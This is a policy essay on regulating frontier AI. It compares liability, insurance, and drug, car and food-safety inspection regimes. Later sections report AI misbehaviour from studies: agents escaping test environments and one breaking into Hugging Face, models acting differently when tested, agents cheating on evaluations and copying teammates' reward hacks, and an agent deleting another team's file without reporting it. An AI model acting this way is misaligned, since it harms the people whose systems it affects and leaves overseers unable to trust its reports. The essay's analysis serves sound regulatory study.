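Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and a new model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the firm can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is 1% of that, or $0.5 billion. A $2 billion safety measure that removed the danger would leave society $8 billion better off on balance but the firm $1.5 billion worse off, so a firm that cared only about money would not buy it.

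This problem arises only when the harm is larger than the firm's assets. The same developer could pay in full for a wrongful death, so liability can still deter ordinary injuries. A developer worth $500 billion would also have more to lose, with an expected loss of $5 billion, half the expected harm. But a technology company's value consists largely of the profits investors expect it to make, and a catastrophe would probably destroy most of those expected profits before any victim collected damages.

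Small developers can run out of money much sooner. Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in 2023. It entered bankruptcy and put itself up for sale in October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, so the lawsuits were not necessarily the main cause. Bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against a company and leaves injured people to share what remains with its other creditors.

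Compulsory insurance could reduce the gap. The owners of nuclear reactors must buy about $500 million of private cover for each site and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. If the developer in the example had to carry $200 billion of cover, victims could collect up to $250 billion. Insurers would charge at least $2 billion for that cover and might require outside tests first. However, the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had only about $700 billion in capital in 2024 to cover every hurricane, earthquake and other disaster. They also have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a price.

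The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages, which go beyond the cost of the injury, when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked a catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI commentary likewise calls for developers to face consequences for limited harms that show a catastrophe was reasonably likely. In the example, a 10% chance of a near miss that led to a $10 billion award would add $1 billion to the firm's expected loss, tripling it. Closing the whole gap would require adding $9.5 billion. Since the firm can pay no more than $50 billion, near misses would need a probability of at least 19%, even if each one bankrupted the firm.

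Existing law would not allow such awards in most cases. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If a break-in cost its victim $10 million, punitive damages would therefore normally have to be less than $100 million. Courts can give some weight to harm that nearly happened, but if a near miss hurts nobody, there may be no one who can sue. A legislature that wanted much larger penalties would do better to write them into a statute.

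### How drugs and cars combine the two

Drug companies can face lawsuits even over drugs the FDA has approved. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug in a dangerous way. The manufacturer argued in its defense that the FDA had approved the drug's label. The Supreme Court let her keep her damages, partly because the manufacturer was responsible for its label and the FDA had limited resources to monitor thousands of drugs.

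Car makers certify their own designs, and the federal statute says that meeting a safety standard does not exempt them from liability. Lawsuits sometimes expose defects that the regulator missed. NHTSA twice declined to open a formal investigation into General Motors cars whose airbags failed to deploy. Years after the first deaths, an engineer working on a lawsuit for a dead driver's family discovered that the company had quietly changed the ignition switch, which could slip out of position and cut the power. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually linked the defect to 124 deaths.

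The AI LEAD Act would adopt a similar arrangement. A model that broke a safety rule would count as defective, while a court could consider compliance with the rule but would not have to clear the developer because of it. Plaintiffs as well as regulators could then use developers' safety reports and test results. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a different approach in the RISE Act, which VentureBeat (2025) describes as conditional protection from lawsuits in return for disclosure.

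The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks most state-law suits over the safety of medical devices that have passed the FDA's full approval process. If Congress gave AI developers the same protection and a regulator approved a dangerous model on weak evidence, people injured by the model might have nobody to sue.

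## How far the comparison with food safety holds

Lawyers look to drugs and cars for precedents, but in public debate about AI the usual comparison is with food. Supporters of stricter rules often point out that a sandwich shop needs an inspection before it opens and a frontier model does not. This is broadly right, but many of them want the government to approve models, and food law mostly regulates kitchens, factories and the people who run them. It seldom requires approval for products.

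### Sandwiches, tacos and milk

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience at a London festival in September 2023 that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*). His own proposal bore little resemblance to food safety rules. He wanted governments to ban certain behaviour, such as AI systems copying themselves or hacking into computers, and to fine an offending developer 10% of its annual revenue.

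Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, made the line a slogan. He told Euronews (2025) that AI was "less regulated than sandwiches" in the United States. In *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, he told Kulp (2025) that anyone opening a sandwich shop near Times Square needs a health inspector to check the kitchen before selling the first sandwich, but a company can release superintelligence without any inspector or approval. By July 2026 there was a longer version of the story. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, the inspector finds 18 rats in the kitchen, the owner offers instead to release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds and a bioweapons assistant for terrorists, and the inspector has to agree that this is legal.

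In *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (Times Union, 2025), Lionel Levine, who teaches and researches AI safety, wrote that a New York taco seller needs a licence, a food safety course and an inspection, while a company can train a powerful model "without even writing a safety plan". *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Smith, Microsoft's president, made the comparison with milk, telling the BBC that every carton is subject to safety rules and inspection. Smith thought the most important question was whether government evaluators should sign off frontier models before release.

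Existing laws do apply to AI, so Tegmark was wrong to tell Kulp that the industry was "basically not regulated at all". PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) describes state attorneys general using consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws against AI. Knowingly helping a terrorist build a biological weapon is a federal crime, whatever tool the helper uses. But these laws mostly apply after a company has done something wrong, and Tegmark's story is about what happens before the first sale.

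### What a taco vendor does before the first sale

The vendor first needs a personal licence. NYC Business' *Mobile Food Vending License* explains that applicants must apply in person and pass the Health Department's food protection course. Anyone who fails the final exam has to pay again and retake the course. Employees need a licence too, even if they work on a cart for only one day, according to NYC Department of Small Business Services' *Street Vending in NYC*.

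The cart needs its own permit before the vendor can sell food from it. According to the NYC Health Department's *Mobile Food Vendors*, a new year-round permit requires a second, supervisory licence, which the city is offering to people on waiting lists from 2022. Before getting the permit, the vendor must also sign up with a commissary, an approved depot that stores and cleans carts, and show the agreement to the inspector who examines the cart.

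| | Taco cart in New York City | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for the people | A licence for every worker, after a course and an exam | None |
| Permission for the product or equipment | A permit for the cart, after an inspection | None. A developer may volunteer for federal testing. |
| Written safety plan | Usually none, beyond the commissary agreement | California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it |
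| Information for customers | A letter grade on the cart, based on inspection scores | California requires a transparency report at release |
| Routine checks | Inspections, and cleaning at the commissary at least once a day | No government inspections |

Tegmark and Levine are right about permission, but Tegmark's Times Square example has exceptions. New York's public inspection records include a category for pre-permit inspections of restaurants that are already operating, so some shops evidently start selling food before they are inspected. Levine's complaint about safety plans was fair in June 2025, but California now requires large developers to write them, while a vendor selling ordinary tacos generally doesn't need a written hazard analysis.

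Counting the vendor's duties also exaggerates how much of the regulation concerns food safety. The cart must stand at least ten feet from a crosswalk and no more than 18 inches from the kerb, on a pavement at least 12 feet wide. The city limits the number of permits mainly because pavements are crowded, and this limit creates the waiting lists. New local laws will add 11,000 permits by the Health Department's count, or 12,780 by the Department of Small Business Services', but the increase doesn't reflect a change in how safe the carts' food is.

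Unlike a taco vendor, a street vendor who sells only books or art doesn't need a vending licence, because the First Amendment protects the sale of expressive material. This may help explain why AI isn't regulated like food. In *Why is AI so unregulated*, the blogger worldspiritsockpuppet speculates that people think of computing as ideas and information, which ought to be free, and so find it unnatural to regulate. A reader replied that banking also happens on computers and is among the most regulated industries, and suggested that AI is simply new. The reader's explanation is probably better, since Congress left food and drugs largely unregulated for decades before it acted.

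### Meat

Federal meat inspectors come closest to the inspector in Tegmark's story. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing plants, and Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act within months. Federal inspectors examine each animal before slaughter and each carcass afterwards, and a slaughter line cannot run without them. They also visit plants that process meat but don't slaughter animals, at least once per shift. Meat that passes gets a mark of inspection, and selling meat across state lines without the mark is illegal. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) can therefore close a plant by withdrawing its inspectors.

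The largest meatpackers first opposed the law and then supported it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, explains that inspection restored their customers' confidence, and that they won a concession making taxpayers pay for the inspections. Smaller rivals found the other costs of compliance harder to bear. AI companies that ask for regulation have also prompted suspicion that they want rules that would favor them over smaller rivals.

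For most of the twentieth century, inspectors relied on sight, touch and smell. They could find a diseased carcass or a dirty floor but couldn't see bacteria. In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain infected more than 700 people with a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, and four children died. Three years later, the USDA required meat and poultry plants to adopt HACCP, the system of hazard plans described earlier.

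HACCP came out of the space programme. In the 1960s the food company Pillsbury was making meals for astronauts, and found that testing enough of the finished food to be confident of its safety would use up much of each batch. It decided to control each step of production instead. The system has seven principles, shown here for a plant that makes cooked, frozen burger patties:

1. Analyse the hazards. Raw beef may carry *E. coli*.
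2. Identify the critical control points, where the plant can prevent or remove a hazard. Cooking is one.
3. Set a critical limit for each point. The middle of each patty might have to reach 155°F for 16 seconds.
4. Monitor the limit. A worker measures patties from each batch.
5. Plan corrective actions. If a batch is too cool, the plant cooks it again or destroys it, then finds out what went wrong.
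6. Verify that the system works. The plant checks its thermometers and sends samples to a laboratory.
7. Keep records that an inspector can follow.

A new plant must have its food safety plan ready before inspectors will let it operate, and then has up to 90 days to show that the plan works in practice. The USDA does not approve the plan in advance. Inspectors judge it while the plant is running, and they can stop production if the plan fails.

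The USDA had less success when it tried to regulate contamination in the meat itself. It set limits on salmonella in raw ground beef and moved to withdraw its inspectors from Supreme Beef, a Texas company that had repeatedly failed the tests. In 2001 a federal appeals court stopped the agency, holding that the statute let it act only against insanitary conditions in a plant and that the salmonella might have arrived in the meat the company bought. An AI law that covered only conditions at the developer might have a similar gap if the danger came from a model the developer had bought or copied from someone else.

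### Factories, milk and ingredients

The FDA regulates most food other than meat and poultry, and it relies much less on permission. A food factory must register with the agency, but registration only gives notice and doesn't imply approval. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 also requires factories to identify hazards, adopt controls that prevent or greatly reduce them, and set these out in a written plan. They must then monitor the controls and keep records. Small firms have lighter duties. The factory keeps the plan on site and doesn't send it to the FDA for approval, so an inspector may first read it years after production begins.

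The 2011 Act requires the FDA to inspect high-risk domestic factories at least every three years and others at least every five. It also gave the agency two emergency powers. The FDA can order a recall if there is a reasonable probability that a food will cause serious illness or death, but it must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. It can also suspend a factory's registration, which stops the factory from shipping anything. The FDA first used the suspension power in 2012 against Sunland, a peanut butter maker linked to a salmonella outbreak. The USDA has many inspectors but still cannot order a recall of meat, so it has to ask the company to recall it voluntarily.

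These powers resemble the emergency stop in the FRONTIER Act, and they worked without a system for approving each food. But the FDA could link Sunland's peanut butter to the outbreak by testing samples from patients and jars. An official trying to stop a model before it causes a catastrophe would have to decide without that kind of evidence, because the harm would not have happened yet.

Smith chose milk, the strongest example of the three foods because it is the most closely controlled. Under a model ordinance that states have adopted, officials inspect dairy farms at least twice a year and milk plants at least every three months. Plants heat the milk to a set temperature for a set time. Officials don't check each carton, but every tanker load must pass a test for common antibiotics before its milk goes into production. That test takes minutes and has a clear limit, and regulators lack a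 comparable test for most frontier AI hazards.

New ingredients are the main exception to the rule that foods don't need approval before sale. Since 1958, a company that wants to use a new additive has had to satisfy the FDA that there is a reasonable certainty of no harm. Congress exempted substances, such as vinegar, that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). But the FDA lets companies decide for themselves whether a new ingredient is GRAS, and they don't have to notify the agency. In 2013 the Pew Charitable Trusts estimated that companies had put about 1,000 substances into food on this basis without notifying the FDA.

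In 2022 hundreds of people fell ill after eating a lentil dish from the company Daily Harvest, which blamed an ingredient called tara flour. The FDA had not reviewed the flour, and it took until 2024 to announce that the flour did not qualify as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. directed the agency to explore ending companies' ability to declare ingredients GRAS themselves without notifying it. The FDA then planned a rule that would require companies to notify it of these ingredients, but not to get its approval.

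GRAS is a useful warning for anyone drafting an AI approval law. Developers update their models constantly, so a workable law would need to exempt minor changes. If developers could decide privately which changes were minor, they might use the exemption for most new models. Requiring them to notify the regulator of each exempt change would at least let the regulator object.

### Two regulators for one sandwich

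States, counties and cities regulate restaurants like the shop in Tegmark's story. They adopt versions of the FDA's model Food Code, issue the permits and send the inspectors, and no federal agency licenses the shop. A new federal AI inspectorate would therefore have little in common with the local office that inspects it.

Federal agencies split responsibility for packaged sandwiches sold across state lines. The USDA regulates factories that make open-faced meat sandwiches and inspects them daily. The FDA regulates factories that make meat sandwiches with two slices of bread, and visited them about once every five years, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found no difference in risk between the two kinds of sandwich and has for years cited the split as an example of incoherent food law.

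Food law developed through separate statutes, and each agency's authority depends on legal categories that correspond poorly to the risk of contamination. Computation thresholds could divide AI models just as arbitrarily. The 2011 Act at least requires factories to control any hazard they can reasonably foresee, whether or not it appears on a list.

### Whether inspection works

The best-known study of restaurant inspection seemed to show a large benefit. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade based on their inspection scores. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) compared hospital admissions for food-related illness in the county with those elsewhere in California, before and after the change. Admissions in the county fell by about 20% relative to the rest of the state. Inspection scores rose, and customers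 began to favour cleaner restaurants. Advocates of disclosure in many fields have since cited the study.

A later study did not support the finding that restaurant grading in Los Angeles reduced illness. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) used more years of hospital data and added illnesses that doctors must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles had therefore been unusually high and then returned to normal. The same comparison showed the same apparent benefit in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading.

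This weakens the case for grades more than the case for inspection, because Los Angeles inspected its restaurants both before and after 1998. It bears most directly on the middle position in the AI debate, which expects published information to change behaviour. Restaurants raised their scores, but this apparently did not reduce illness among their customers. A developer could likewise publish an excellent safety framework and still have just as many incidents.

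The evidence for inspections themselves is better, although the strongest study concerns workplaces. California's safety agency randomly chose some firms in high-hazard industries for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency could have chosen but did not. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

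Random selection makes this study much more convincing than the restaurant studies. But it measured ordinary injuries, such as falls and crushed fingers, which are common enough to count. The inspectors could also order repairs and fine employers. Nobody could run the same trial on catastrophic AI risk, because there are only about five frontier developers and there have been no catastrophes so far to compare. The study could be a guide to smaller events, such as agents reaching outside systems during tests.

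Inspectors also have to agree on what they see. In an experiment in Seattle's King County, Ho sent pairs of health inspectors into the same restaurants and had each record violations separately. They disagreed roughly 60% of the time, although they were applying the same code. Inspectors of AI systems would have to apply a newer code and make harder judgements.

The GAO reported in January 2025 that the FDA had not met its targets for food inspections since 2018, partly because of the pandemic and partly because it lacked staff. The 2011 Act called for 19,200 foreign inspections a year, but the agency averaged 917, or about 5%. Middleton (2019), in *Mobile Food Vending Regulation in New York City*, counted 25 field inspectors for about 4,900 food carts and trucks, or nearly 200 each. Frontier AI is much easier to cover, because 25 inspectors would be enough to place five at each leading developer,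 though they would be harder to hire.

Even daily inspection doesn't protect people if nobody acts on the findings. In the year before a listeria outbreak at a Boar's Head plant in Virginia, inspectors recorded 69 violations, including mould and insects. The plant stayed open until its deli meat had infected people in many states, ten of whom died in 2024. An AI inspectorate would need clear authority to stop work, and it would have to use that authority in practice.

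Private auditors did worse than public inspectors in some of the cases that led to tougher law. In 2008 an auditor hired by the Peanut Corporation of America rated its Georgia plant "superior". The plant's products then caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people and helped persuade Congress to pass the 2011 Act. In 2011 another auditor gave a Colorado melon farm 96 points out of 100 shortly before its melons started a listeria outbreak that killed 33. Both companies paid for their own audits. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would be licensed, but they would still depend on developers for work.

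### A hazard plan for AI

Under a method taken from food law, an AI developer could write a hazard plan for each stage of its work, and inspectors could check whether the developer followed it. This method doesn't require regulators to certify a whole model as safe. The table outlines such a plan for two hazards.

| HACCP principle | An AI agent breaks out of a test | A model helps someone make a biological weapon |
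|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Agents with hacking tools have reached outside systems during tests | The model could supply steps that a beginner doesn't know |
| Control point | Setting up the test environment | Training, the decision to release, and filters on the live service |
| Critical limit | No working connection from the environment to the internet | No agreed figure |
| Monitoring | An automatic alert on any traffic leaving the environment | Staff review a sample of suspicious conversations |
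| Corrective action | Stop the run, keep the logs and tell the owner of any system affected | Suspend the account and repair the filter, or withdraw the model |
| Verification | An outside team tries to get out before the test begins | Outside experts try to defeat the filters |
| Records | Network settings, alerts and who responded | Test results, filter changes and suspended accounts |

Like the plan for burgers, the plan for breakouts sets a limit that an outsider could check in a day and specifies what a worker should do after finding a breach. It would not be foolproof, since an agent may find a route that the outside team missed. According to Tegmark, the OpenAI agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 spent four and a half days on its task. An alert on unusual traffic, with someone on duty to respond, might have shortened the episode considerably.

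A HACCP-style plan for biological weapons risks would lack a known critical limit, the figure that makes HACCP work. A developer could promise that its filters will block 99% of dangerous requests, but nobody knows whether 99% is enough when an attacker can ask a hundred times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Inspectors could still check whether the developer ran its tests, secured its model weights and answered its alerts, but they would not know whether the plan was good enough.

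California's framework and incident-reporting duties already supply part of a comparable system for AI. The missing parts are an inspector with a right to enter and a rule, like the one in the 2011 Food Safety Modernization Act, that the controls must work. Congress could add both without creating a system for approving models.

It could also borrow the meat industry's grant of inspection, which is a licence for the plant. A developer would need permission to operate a laboratory that trained frontier models, and would lose it if inspectors found that the controls were failing. That would fit Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies, and it would cover internal use because inspectors would have authority inside the laboratory. Supporters of approval could reasonably call this licensing, but it would resemble the rules for a sandwich shop, which has to show that its kitchen is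 clean without proving anything about its sandwiches. Tegmark wants a different requirement. He told Democracy Now! that companies should have to demonstrate that a system doesn't cause harm before they release it, as drug makers do.

### Where the comparison weakens

Food makers know most of their hazards. Regulators publish lists of the bacteria, chemicals and foreign objects that turn up in each type of food, and a new factory can start from the list. Scientists only recognised the Jack in the Box strain as a cause of disease in 1982, but it was a new case of a familiar problem, that food can carry germs. A more capable AI model may be able to do something that no earlier model could, so last year's hazard analysis may omit an important hazard.

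Food tests are also more repeatable than tests of AI models. Two competent laboratories that culture the same sample for salmonella will usually agree. A model's results can change with the wording of a question or the tools the tester provides, and some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

Variation between batches is a less straightforward difference. One tray of chicken may be contaminated and the next clean, so a factory has to keep checking. Copies of a model are identical, which ought to make testing easier, because a result for one copy holds for all. But any flaw is also in every copy from the first day. The variation comes from users, who put the model to millions of purposes that nobody could sample in advance.

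Food is harder to recall than a hosted model but easier to recall than published weights. In 2008 a California meat company recalled 143 million pounds of beef, and people had already eaten much of it. But beef eventually spoils, while a downloaded model can keep working for as long as somebody has a computer to run it.

How much failure a safety system can tolerate also depends on the scale of the harm. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has long estimated that contaminated food makes 48 million Americans ill each year and kills about 3,000. Under food law, regulators expect some contaminated products to get through and concentrate on finding them quickly. That approach suits AI hazards that do a little harm at a time, but not the sudden catastrophes that most concern supporters of pre-market approval.

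### Laws that came before good tests

Defenders of the comparison answer most of these points by noting that Congress sent inspectors into slaughterhouses before microbiology could guide their work. The inspectors of 1906 had no test for *E. coli*, and the USDA adopted HACCP 90 years later. On this view, the law created a body of people who worked in the plants every day and could use better methods once they were developed.

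The history only partly supports the reply. Inspectors in 1906 could see much of what worried the public, such as diseased animals, rotten meat and rats. AI inspectors could begin with similarly visible hazards, such as an unlocked server or a test environment connected to the internet. But slaughterhouse inspectors did little about invisible hazards for most of a century, and customers may have trusted the inspection mark more than it deserved.

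Steamboats offer a closer comparison, because Congress regulated them while engineers were still learning why boilers burst. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes three acts of Congress. In 1838, after an explosion near Cincinnati left about 150 people dead or missing, Congress required boats to carry certificates from inspectors appointed by local judges. The statute did not define a safe boiler, so each inspector decided what counted as safe, and many of the people who understood boilers had a financial interest in making them. Disasters continued, and in 1852 Congress specified boiler materials and required a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with water under pressure to see whether it holds. It also licensed pilots and engineers. In 1871, six years after the *Sultana* exploded and killed well over a thousand people, Congress created a national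 inspection service with uniform qualifications.

The first steamboat law came 14 years before a test was required, and it seems to have achieved little in that time. This weakens the case for letting an AI inspectorate start work and develop its standards later. Boats kept exploding, but the first law's failures helped Congress write the second, and Congress might have learned less from a voluntary system.

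The note's other example is a rule that was too specific. In 1865 Britain's Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Members were thinking of steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons and frightened horses. The same limits later applied to motor cars weighing about a ton, and Parliament did not repeal the flag rule until 1896. Some writers blame the law for Britain's slow start in making cars, though other countries also had advantages.

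The 1838 inspectors had no limit to enforce, and the British police were enforcing one that no longer made sense. HACCP deals with both problems by requiring the company to set a limit, justify it with evidence and revise it when the process changes, while an inspector checks the work. This suits a technology that changes every few months, but it depends on the inspector knowing enough to recognise a bad limit, and few people outside the AI companies could do that today.

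## Whether a model can be shown to be safe before release

An inspector can check that a developer follows its own safety plan. A regulator with a veto must also decide whether the evidence justifies releasing a model, so it needs tests it can trust.

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell concluded from the history of drug regulation that approval works only if the law can define the product, tests can measure its risks, outsiders can observe its development and the government can enforce bans. They doubted that frontier AI met these conditions yet, but stressed that their analysis was not "an impossibility result".

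### Four conditions for approval

A drug is fairly easy to define because every tablet contains the same molecule, so the FDA can pool data from thousands of patients to learn something about how it will affect the next one. Data on AI models are harder to pool because customers can change the models. A customer can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's own data, or connect it to tools such as a web browser, and either change can alter the risks. A statute can partly address this by stating which changes require a new application. California already takes this approach by requiring a report on each "substantially modified" model.

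Drug regulators also know most of the harms they are looking for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have decades of data on how often they damage it and how that damage progresses. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. With AI, people may not even be able to list all the possible events. Before 2008, financial regulators ran stress tests that did not include a large enough fall in house prices, and people who test AI models could similarly overlook the scenario that matters.

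Testers in 2026 can measure some AI hazards reasonably well, including skill at hacking, but they are much less able to measure the risk of losing control of a model. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

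Drugs are difficult to develop in secret, because a company must file an application with the FDA before testing a new drug on people, and the trials involve hospitals, doctors and statisticians from outside the company. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, can test a model entirely on computers it controls. Training takes so much computing power that data centre owners can probably detect it, but they would not see the test results. Extensive oversight is possible when the law requires it, as in banking, where Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 government examiners. Drug regulation also has gaps. Companies promised 85 further studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments.

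Anyone selling an unapproved drug would struggle to find customers, because insurers wouldn't pay for it and few doctors would prescribe it. A ban on unapproved models could be enforced against the largest American developers, as the Commerce Department showed when Anthropic withdrew two models in June. Enforcing it against people who had downloaded published weights, or against a laboratory abroad, would be much harder. Carpenter and Ezell therefore expect international agreement to matter more for AI than for drugs. They add that competition between countries doesn't always weaken the rules, citing European drug regulation, which began looser than American regulation and became stricter.

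They considered enforcement and measurement the biggest obstacles. Enforcement looks manageable while only about five companies train frontier models, although cheaper training could change that. Measurement is harder for legislators, because Congress can fund the science but can't require it to succeed by a certain date.

### How a drug trial differs from a model evaluation

The table compares a typical late-stage drug trial with a typical evaluation of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools.

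| | Drug trial | Model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint, the outcome measured | A medical event such as a stroke, or a stand-in such as blood pressure | A score, such as the share of tasks the agent completes or cheats on |
| Sample | Hundreds or thousands of patients with the disease | Tasks that the testers wrote or selected |
| Control group | Similar patients, chosen at random, who get a placebo or the usual treatment | An older model, or people working without the model. Often there is none. |
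| What a pass shows | The drug probably does more good than harm in patients like these | The model did not fail these tasks, with these tools, in the time allowed |
| What changes after release | The kinds of patients and the doses | The model's tools, its training and the ingenuity of its users |

Blood pressure is a useful endpoint because decades of research connect it to strokes and heart attacks. Nobody has established a comparable link between a score on an AI test and the chance of a catastrophe.

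A model's test score can depend on how the test defines its terms. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that a chess game would evaluate "your ability". The model used a separate chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang defined the ability as the model's own reasoning, the model did not use the program in any of five attempts. A regulator who saw only the first result might have refused to approve a model whose main fault was misreading an unclear instruction, though its failure to disclose the program is harder to excuse.

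Cheating also distorts measurements of what models can do. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and audited each run. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

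An earlier government audit found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a widely used set of hacking tasks. The two audits counted different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the amount of cheating found depends heavily on how closely auditors look. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting cheating, and proposes planting loopholes in the tasks so that software can record when a model uses one.

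Sample size is less of a problem. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers liver failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that the drug causes it in fewer than about one patient in 1,000. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of patients.) The same arithmetic applies to runs of an agent, so showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without one. No drug company could recruit that many patients, but a developer can run many copies of a model at once.

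This calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Patients in a drug trial have the disease the drug treats, while testers of a model must guess what people will ask it to do. A low average failure rate also gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

AI evaluations can have better control groups than drug trials, because an experimenter can put identical copies of one model in different conditions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. The rate was 94% when the teammate's cheat was recorded as accepted. In some experiments Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, and most agents copied it even when it was labeled "rejected".

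Those results also suggest that a regulator that tested one agent at a time could approve a model that behaves much worse when it works with other agents. A drug company can't alter an approved molecule without going back to the FDA, but an AI model's customers can give it new tools or combine it with other agents at any time after release. They may also fine-tune it in ways that weaken its safeguards.

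Failure on a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the tester may have used a poor prompt or allowed too little time. Success on a test that is too easy doesn't show the upper limit of a model's abilities. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find that limit. METR couldn't establish one and concluded that it would need more hard tasks. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

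### What evaluators could conclude in 2026

Even a careful outside review can leave a regulator unsure what to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the models the company had by mid-July, including one that only its own staff could use. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

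In October, METR published an assessment of that claim by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

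The review was relatively light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but required no redactions.

Under an approval law, the outcome would depend on the standard of proof. METR's findings would support release if the statute required the regulator to act on its best estimate of the risk, but would support refusal if the developer had to prove that the risk was low. For current models, the choice of standard may matter more than any improvement in testing.

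METR's other reviews raise the same difficulty. In May 2026 METR agreed with the conclusion of an earlier Anthropic argument about the risks of automating AI research, but judged the argument inadequately supported. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

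If evaluators judge a model safe because of what it cannot do, they have to repeat that judgement whenever a stronger model appears. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities they track were getting harder to measure. Outside evaluators also have little time. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks to study whether the model would speed up AI research. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic could edit the summary of the evaluation before METR approved the final text.

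Tests seem able to tell models apart. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other extreme, Faisal (2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one example, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a company's record is a poor substitute for testing each model.

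A regulator could use such a test to set a relative standard, refusing any model that cheated much more often than the best ones already on sale. The FDA clears many medical devices by comparing them with existing ones. But a relative standard would not show that even the best model was safe enough. An agent that cheated on 0.8% of its tasks and completed 1,000 a day would cheat about eight times a day. Most of those lapses might be trivial, and nobody knows how well the cheating rate predicts a disaster.

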